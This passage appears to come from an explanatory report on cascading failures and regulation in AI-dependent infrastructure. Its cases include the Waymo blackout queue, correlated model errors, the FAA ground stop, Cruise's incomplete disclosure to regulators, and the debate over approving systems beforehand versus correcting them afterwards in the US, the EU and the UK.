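2. Hundreds of traffic signals went dark, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.
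3. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. As Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains, a car occasionally asks remote staff to confirm its choice.
4. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed and answers came late.
5. Some cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve round them. Waymo suspended the service.

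Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, so the software could usually handle one. This figure would be more informative with a count of how often cars got stuck. If 70 cars had got stuck, the success rate would have been about 99%, but those cars could still have blocked a lot of streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. The company also acknowledged that its delayed responses added to the congestion.

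Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether the phone network had failed, the cars had rejected the advice they received, or Waymo had a poor system for sorting requests. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, but doesn't show that the sorting was at fault. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may release a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for help. Smith suggests that the difficulty may come from treating each car as independent instead of managing the fleet as one system.

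### How a small increase creates a queue

Suppose 800 robotaxis together make 200 requests an hour on a normal day, and each request takes a remote worker 30 seconds. That adds up to 100 minutes of work an hour, which occupies fewer than two people. A company with ten people on duty would seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

Now a blackout raises the number of requests to 1,600 an hour, or two per car. They would need 800 minutes of work in each hour, which is more than 13 people can do. Ten people can answer 1,200, so the queue starts to grow at a rate of 400 an hour:

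1,600 − 10 × (3,600 ÷ 30) = 400

Stopped cars do not reach new signals, so the queue would eventually level off at 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet. The other 600 would make 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the staff could answer, and each stopped car would wait about ten minutes. If blocked streets caused the moving cars to ask three times an hour instead of twice, the queue would level off at half the fleet.

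Every car and worker in this example still performs as well as before. The problem is that the cars assume someone will answer quickly, which the staff can do only below 1,200 requests an hour. Testing one car at one dark signal would miss this problem, as would reviewing records from ordinary days. A contract would expose it if it stated both the staff's limit and the number of requests to expect in a blackout.

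Near capacity, small improvements have large effects. If workers answered each request in 20 seconds instead of 30, the same ten people could handle 1,800 requests an hour, and no lasting queue would form.

Waymo's fix also aims to let cars cross more decisively. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company began updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts. On the day of the blackout, it had directed cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in phases to avoid adding to the traffic. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks at crossings where the software used to be uncertain. The update depends on the cars receiving correct outage information while part of the city has no electricity.

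### Leveson's analysis applied to the blackout

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from what people want to avoid and works back to the instructions that could cause it. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, sets out four steps:

1. State the losses, such as injuries or a delayed ambulance, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car stationary in an intersection.
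2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could create a hazard if it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

In San Francisco, the control structure would include the cars, the remote staff, the managers who can suspend the service, the city's signals and the utility. The table applies the third step to one instruction, a remote worker's confirmation that a car may cross.

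| Problem with the confirmation | How it could cause harm | A rule to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | The car waits inside the intersection | A car must clear the intersection before it waits |
| It comes when crossing is dangerous | The worker cannot see a cyclist on an unlit street | A confirmation never overrides the car's own detection of an obstacle |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | Traffic has changed, or the car in front is still stuck | Confirmations expire quickly, and staff release the front car first |
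| It lasts too long | The car still treats a signal as dark after the power returns | The confirmation ends when the signal lights up |

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons a confirmation might be late. An obvious one is having too few staff for the number of requests. This leads to another rule, under which managers could suspend the service before waits become long. To do so, they would need to see the length of the queue and know about the power cut. A conventional analysis that looked only for parts that could break might have missed this problem, because the remote support service had not broken.

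This example has the benefit of hindsight, and a team using STPA in 2024 might have left out power cuts. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons, only the analysts using STPA found the cause of a past accident that they had not been told about. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, so they have an interest in the result. STPA doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, so engineers still need calculations like the one for the queue to decide how many staff or cars to allow.

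### One model or cloud behind many systems

Suppose 50 water companies use AI to forecast demand, and each supplier's service fails one day in 500. If every company has its own supplier and the failures are independent, usually only one company loses its forecast on a day when any service fails. If all 50 use the same supplier, they all lose their forecasts on the same day. Each company's safety case would contain the same failure rate either way, but neighbouring companies could lend one another staff during a failure only if they had separate suppliers.

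An outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 affected Signal, Snapchat and several British banks. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two copies of a program that kept internet addresses up to date. One copy ran late and installed an old list of addresses just as the other was deleting old lists, which left a major database service in Virginia with no address. That service recovered within about three hours, but others took until the afternoon, partly because the system that manages Amazon's servers had a backlog it could not clear, much like the queue of robotaxis.

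In *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that such outages have confirmed their 2024 warning about relying on a few cloud companies. They see AI adding to this concentration. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security problems ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect a similar pattern with AI, and they want operators and governments to act before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become too expensive. The history supports their concern about timing but cannot show how often AI will cause failures.

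### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from several suppliers gives less protection if those models fail on the same inputs. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

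A utility that asks a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions with four possible answers. If their errors were independent and random, both would give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, this rises to 3%. Shared errors are a reason to give the models' agreement less weight, but they don't justify using worse models, which still make more errors in total.

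Correlated errors matter across companies too. If every utility in a region overestimates the power available during an unusual cold spell, each may plan to buy electricity from the others. Each plan might be reasonable on its own, but the plans could not all work at once.

### When one agent accepts another's error

AI agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Suppose one agent summarises a water plant's readings and writes "flow normal" although one meter has failed. A planning agent then schedules pump maintenance, and a third agent approves the schedule after checking that it is consistent with the summary. This check misses the mistake because the summary states the doubtful reading as fact, with no sign that it came from a failed meter.

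*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, examined records of language-model agents working in teams and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example because one withheld information or ignored what another reported. Others came from poor instructions, or from checks that were missing or too shallow to find the error.

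How the agents are organised affects how far an error spreads. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues deliberately made some agents unreliable. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17-fold in groups whose agents did not check one another, and about fourfold in groups with a central coordinator.

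The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and today's agents probably make fewer mistakes, but good checks still matter. In the mathematics projects described earlier, a proof checker kept agents from building on one another's invalid steps. A water plant has no equivalent checker for a report of "flow normal", but it could require every agent to pass on the source of each fact and have the final check read the meters directly.

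### AI and the power grid

Data centres need electricity, and grid operators are starting to rely on AI that runs in data centres. Pendleton and colleagues emphasise that this dependence is mutual and also includes water and telecommunications. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that a disruption in data centres could cause failures in other critical systems.

Data centres can already disturb the grid without any fault in their own equipment. On 10 July 2024, a failed component on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. An *Incident Review* (2025) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid, explains that many data centres switch to backup power if they detect several dips within a minute. About 60 of them did so at almost the same time, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts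 of demand, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. Voltage and frequency then rose because power stations were producing too much. Staff had to reconnect many data centres by hand, so demand returned slowly.

Each data centre's protection worked as designed, but so many centres reacting in the same way endangered the grid. Operators kept the grid stable. The centres ran all kinds of computing, not just AI, but as AI makes data centres larger, the same reaction could remove far more demand.

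A harmful loop would require several failures together. A grid disturbance might push data centres onto generators, some generators might fail to start, and the grid operator might then lose a forecasting model when it was most useful. The operator can break this loop by keeping an older forecasting method on a computer in the control room.

### The ground stop of November 2026

A small fault can spread through a large system even when no AI is involved. On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The FAA stopped nearly all departures until 8.15 that evening, the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The problem disrupted more than 18,000 flights and affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to the Straits Times' *L3Harris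 blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

The trouble began at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new network device. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports what FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress. Technicians failed to install the device on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, it still had trouble connecting because of a fault in a fibre-optic line, but a technician "forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

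The flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to FAA figures in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). A modern network could easily handle this number, but it overwhelmed the FAA's old equipment and at times disrupted both the main and the backup lines to the centres. L3Harris took several hours to find the source, according to *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (CBS News, 2026). The network stabilised once the company had blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas.

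Much of this resembles the accidents Perrow described. Bedford described a design flaw that nobody noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). L3Harris had installed 68 similar devices without trouble. By the 3/n formula, that record shows only that fewer than about 4.4% go wrong, and it is little evidence about a fault that needs an unusual combination of conditions.

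### Why the cause took weeks to settle

On the evening of the ground stop, reporters asked whether SMART, the FAA's new AI tool, could have contributed. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART only makes recommendations to controllers and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems they use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The lack of a connection was good evidence that SMART had not contributed, although investigators had not yet found the cause.

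Other statements from that evening needed correcting. Officials blamed ageing equipment and pointed out that recently installed digital equipment had kept working. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that by the next day they were looking at L3Harris's upgrade. Old equipment did fail, but under a load produced by a new device. Investigators later recreated the fault in a laboratory, according to a CNN report relayed by Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026). Recreating the fault provides much stronger evidence than a plausible story, because investigators could change one condition at a time and see whether the flood still occurred.

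The organisations involved still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, says the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports that Bedford emphasised the fibre line, while Duffy believed L3Harris had configured the router wrongly. These accounts may describe different parts of the same chain of events. According to Ryan's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had still not handed over its logs.

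None of these explanations involves AI. If the FAA had wrongly blamed SMART and switched it off, the network would have been just as vulnerable. Instead, the FAA identified the function that had caused the flood and disabled it on more than 60 other routers. Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and overlook an AI tool that contributed to a failure. If an operator follows an AI tool's bad advice, the records may show only the operator's action. The dispute over Amazon's outages shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards what part an AI tool played. Investigators need a record of what the AI recommended and what people knew and did, and they need to know whether the failure happens again without the recommendation.

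### Keeping a failure small

**Isolation** stops a fault from reaching other parts of the system. If the FAA's network had automatically disconnected any site that sent hundreds of connection attempts in a few seconds, the flood might not have spread beyond Arkansas. This would sometimes disconnect a healthy site, but controllers can cope with losing one radio site far more easily than with unreliable signals at 17 centres. The same reasoning favours keeping an AI adviser on a separate network, as the FAA did with SMART.

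Diversity reduces the chance that one fault disables everything, but correlated errors limit its value, as in the earlier calculation for a car's AI and its guard. Diversity can also create new faults. L3Harris blames the ground stop on two types of router that did not work together. A network with only one type would have avoided that mismatch, but any flaw in that type would have been present everywhere. Diversity helps more when the alternatives work separately, like a paper map beside a navigation system, than when they have to exchange data constantly.

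**Spare capacity** gives people time to respond. The robotaxi company with 1,600 requests an hour would need at least 14 remote workers, and probably several more because requests arrive in bursts. The company could also reduce demand. Ten workers could support 600 cars that each make two requests an hour, so parking 200 of the company's 800 cars as soon as the power failed would prevent a lasting queue. The FAA's ground stop also reduced demand by keeping new flights from taking off, so controllers could concentrate on the more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air.

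Companies tend to cut spare capacity because it looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of AI infrastructure to check that one component's failure does not bring down the rest. Such a test could be cheap. For example, a robotaxi company could simulate every traffic signal in a district failing and measure how long its real staff took to respond.

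**Manual operation** is the last resort when the automation fails or nobody can trust it. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three electricity companies. The companies restored power within hours by sending workers to the substations to close the switches by hand. This worked because the switches still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene. To keep manual operation possible, a utility has to retain enough staff to run the network by hand and keep them in practice, as Bainbridge advised.

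## Whether to approve systems beforehand or correct them afterwards

A utility can save money every year by cutting the staff who could run its network by hand, and outsiders may not notice the loss until the automation fails. Some people want an independent authority to check such decisions before anyone relies on the system. Others think companies can judge their own safety evidence, as long as regulators can order recalls and injured people can sue.

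### What each system lets a regulator see

The EU, the UK and Japan use type approval for cars. The maker submits documents and a sample vehicle to an authority, and the authority or a laboratory it appoints checks them against the rules. The authority also checks that the factory can build identical copies. Nobody may sell the model until the authority approves it, and the maker must go back to the authority if a later software update affects what it approved. Under the UN's new rules for automated driving, the authority also examines the safety case.

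Under self-certification in the United States, NHTSA writes the standards and makers certify that their vehicles meet them, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. NHTSA can later test cars, demand data and order recalls, but it usually sees a maker's evidence only after it has found a reason to ask for it.

Tesla's Cybercab shows how late a regulator's review can come. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few of these robotaxis, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified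 the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had instead asked NHTSA for permission and received it in July.

The audit concerns whether the vehicle complies with existing standards, but no federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to add tests of driving behaviour before President Trump's term ends. He wants objective standards so that a maker can know for certain whether its car complies.

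Some states already require approval. In California, a company needs permits from the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission before it can run a paid driverless service.

### The cost of waiting

The Office of Rep. Latta, in *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), argues for a federal law on driverless cars by citing the nearly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. If such cars did a tenth of the country's driving at half the human death rate, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. A review that delayed them by a year would therefore lead to about 2,000 more deaths, and nobody could identify which of the people killed would have been saved.

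In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, partly because the cars kept improving in use. Over several decades, it could save hundreds of thousands more lives.

That conclusion assumes that the first cars really are 10% safer. Kalra's earlier report with Paddock found that showing even a 20% reduction in deaths would probably take 11 billion miles of driving. Someone therefore has to judge from weaker evidence whether a car has reached the threshold, and the disagreement is about whether its maker alone should do so. Machines also make errors of their own while removing human ones, so it isn't enough to point out that human error causes most crashes, as a congressman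 quoted in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) does.

The harm from delay depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo's cars drive about 208 million miles a year, over which human drivers would cause about three deaths at the national rate. If Waymo halved that number, a year without its service would mean one or two more deaths, and its record suggests there would also be about 650 more injury crashes. This is much less harm than 2,000 deaths, so a few months of review early on may be acceptable. Opponents of review can answer that a company has to run a small fleet before a large one, so an early delay also postpones the larger benefits.

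### The case for outside approval

Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a company's road tests. The company gains from launching early, holds nearly all the evidence and bears only part of the harm if it is wrong. An outside reviewer has less reason to be optimistic, and a company will probably prepare its safety case more carefully if it knows an outsider will read it. An early disaster can also delay safer systems. Cruise's crash in October 2023 led to the suspension of its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a little over a year later.

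But approving a system beforehand can fail too. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines flew it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software. A regulator that relies on the maker's account can approve a dangerous design, and its approval may reassure airlines and pilots who would otherwise have asked more questions.

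Approval beforehand also suits a finished product better than one that changes every few weeks. A reviewer of Waymo's August 2025 release would have had to foresee the school-bus problem, which Waymo's own engineers had missed. A reviewer could more easily have checked Waymo's later fix for closed freeway lanes before the cars returned. California now requires a similar check before it will lift its freeway ban.

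### What Cruise left out

Correcting systems afterwards depends on the regulator learning what happened. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

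Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it, and relied on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

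The robotaxi's behaviour was a technical fault that engineers could correct, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to do so. Regulators could not have required that correction without knowing about the dragging. They would have depended less on Cruise's staff if a rule had required the company to hand over the original recording automatically after any injury. Even honest reports are hard to interpret without mileage or a clear definition of a crash. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that two senators asked NHTSA to examine crash statistics that Tesla publishes about itself.

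### The bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case but not approval. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) analyses a January draft, which covers automation from Level 3 upwards. Makers would complete a safety case for each version of their driving system, certify that they had done so, and give the case to the regulator on request. Each case would have to cover, among other things, how the car handles school buses, emergency vehicles and pedestrians. Waymo would need nearly five cases a year if its releases are typically about 11 weeks apart, as two of them were in 2025.

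Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing that makers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. The regulator would have to know when to ask for them, and asking would be most useful before a crash. Sidley notes that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, but the draft uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA rejected a safety case, the maker could dispute what those words meant.

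The draft would also stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case. Carmakers want one national standard, and Fox News quotes Tesla and Honda praising the bill for this reason. Sidley expects the draft to override much existing state regulation, but thinks states might keep some power over vehicles already in use, such as revoking an operating licence. California used a power of that kind against both Cruise and Waymo. If states lost this power and NHTSA rarely asked for safety cases, perhaps nobody outside a company would read its safety case.

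One part of the draft would make correction afterwards much more effective. Makers would have to report serious crashes to a national database and report their systems' mileage every quarter for at least five years. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, which IIHS could not do.

A House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she expected an eventual agreement. By June the House Energy and Commerce Committee had still not reached bipartisan consensus, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

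The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill, includes a separate proposal for automated lorries and buses. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) explains that makers of commercial vehicles would have to argue in a safety case that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, and would certify that case themselves. School buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials would still need a person on board. The government could override a state rule only in limited circumstances. The bill would not cover most robotaxis.

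The House transport committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. According to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, the full House had not debated or voted on it by 6 November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters of either proposal would have to reintroduce it. Davis, who opposes the BUILD Act, reports that the committee's likely next chair wants to use it as a starting point.

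### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component, such as a system that monitors water pressure, protects people or the infrastructure itself. An ordinary demand forecast would probably not count. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, keep technical documents, design it for human oversight, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. A utility that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs.

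These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cars remain under type-approval rules, and the AI Act affects them mainly through future changes to those rules.

The AI Act lets makers of the infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without outside approval. They must sign a declaration and register the system with a national authority, which can demand the documents later. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. For a water company's AI, European law will therefore be closer to American self-certification than to European type approval.

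Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval of self-driving cars beforehand with powers to act afterwards. A vehicle needs type approval and then separate authorisation as self-driving, which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company remains responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's mistakes. Ministers can suspend an authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. Under the Act, withholding safety information, as Cruise did, can be a crime. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

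| Arrangement | Who accepts the evidence before use | What an authority normally sees beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | The maker | A certification that the car meets the standards |
| SELF DRIVE Act, January draft | The maker | A certification that a safety case exists |
| UN type approval for automated driving | A public authority | The safety case, an audit of the maker and test results |
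| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A public authority | Evidence about the car and the company responsible for it |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | The maker | A declaration and an entry in a register |

### An air traffic tool and a utility audit

When a public agency uses AI itself, it may have to judge evidence about its own system. The FAA must approve an airliner's software before it carries passengers, but it also runs US air traffic control. In September 2026 it introduced SMART, a tool that combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic and staffing to predict congestion. Specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to follow them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management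 Nationwide*).

SMART, an AI tool for air traffic control, began work around Washington's airports on 21 September. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause it. They understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use. They asked what tests the FAA had done, including in severe weather and with faulty data, what would count as success, and whether anyone had skipped a safety review. They pointed out that government policy classes AI in traffic control as high-impact, which requires testing before use and an independent review. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* that four days after the letter, most Democrats on the House transport committee asked Congress's audit office to investigate.

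On 10 November, day 50 of the planned 90, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 high-altitude centres, and by 12 November the tool covered them all. In the announcement, the agency said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

Those savings, about 30 hours of flying in total, measure the tool's usefulness, not its safety. Even if none of the 180 changes had caused a problem, the 3/n formula would show only that fewer than 1.7% of such changes do. The FAA also gave no figures for advice that managers rejected, which would have revealed more about SMART's mistakes. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had not received "any substantive information proving the system was properly validated". They asked for a reply by 30 November.

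The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly without publishing the results. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has told critics that a human will always manage the airspace. Several people can reject a bad recommendation before it affects a flight, so a mistake would most likely cause congestion or delay, not a collision. This is a good argument for a limited trial but a weaker one for national use, because the same mistake could then create extra work for many busy controllers at once, and people who see mostly good advice tend to check it less.

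A regulator can also inspect the organisation that uses the AI, rather than the AI itself. New York's audit of AI at its utilities takes this approach. An inspector at a utility can learn things that a supplier's test report would not contain, such as whether the company has a complete list of its AI systems, who may overrule them, and when staff last ran the network without them. But a single audit describes only one period, and a utility may know little about a model it rents from a supplier. An audit of systems already in use also comes too late to prevent the first mistake, though it can reveal a weakness before it causes an accident.

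### What lawsuits add

A court can order a company to compensate an injured person, which a recall does not do. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge upheld the verdict and refused a new trial.

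The case also brought out crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, after a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Regulators and other makers can learn from a public trial like this, but they learn much less when a company settles in private.

Lawsuits are slow, however. The verdict came more than six years after the crash and about 20 months after Tesla recalled two million cars over the same system. The $243 million total was also roughly equal to one day of Tesla's 2025 revenue. A company can treat an occasional payment of that size as a business cost, although a long series of them would be harder to ignore.

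Liability works best when the law makes clear who must pay. The BUILD Act would give the maker of a highly automated lorry the duties of a human driver while the system is driving. In the EU, a new product liability law applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person will not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The law covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but a business that loses sales because of a faulty program will usually have to rely on its contract.

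### Why most generated code needs no approval

No authority approves an online shop's code before release, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Approval would be hard to organise. If an inspector needed one working day for each change, a company that released 3,000 changes a week would need 600 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to understand each company's systems, because the same few lines of code can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another.

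Regulators instead check software as part of a product whose failure could hurt people, such as an aircraft or a medical device. Using a coding agent does not exempt the maker from those checks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends security duties to most other products with software, from baby monitors to operating systems. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and the main design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Most makers will assess their own products, but some riskier products will need an outside assessor. The law does not cover a company's internal programs or most websites.

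This leaves most generated code to the companies that use it, which is reasonable when they suffer the harm from its faults. A shop whose checkout fails loses its own sales and can restore the old version. It has less reason to be careful with customers' data, because the customers suffer much of the harm from a theft and may never find out which company lost their details.

### When the first failure is too late

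Correction works if the first failure is small, someone notices it and traces it to its cause, and the operator can stop the system before it happens many more times. Suppose a new fault in a robotaxi fleet injures one extra person per million miles, and the company takes eight weeks after the first injury to install a fix. If the fleet keeps driving 4 million miles a week, the expected number of injuries is:

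1 + (4 million × 8 ÷ 1 million) = 33

With 50 cars driving a total of about 45,000 miles a week, the expected number is 1.4. The first injury would happen after about 22 weeks on average, so the company would learn more slowly but hurt far fewer people. It could also park either fleet on the first day, if it recognised the fault and was willing to lose the income. After the first 737 MAX crash, airlines kept flying the aircraft for more than four months while Boeing worked on a software change, and the second crash killed 157 people.

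A robotaxi that blocks a street or an agent that charges customers twice usually causes harm that a company can limit and mostly repair. A death is permanent, but a record of less serious crashes can sometimes reveal the danger before anyone dies. Other failures give no useful warning. The first theft of a hospital's records can expose every patient, and the first bad command to a region's water treatment can make thousands of people ill before test results come back. A recall would then protect only other hospitals and towns, so these systems need an outside check before they go into use.
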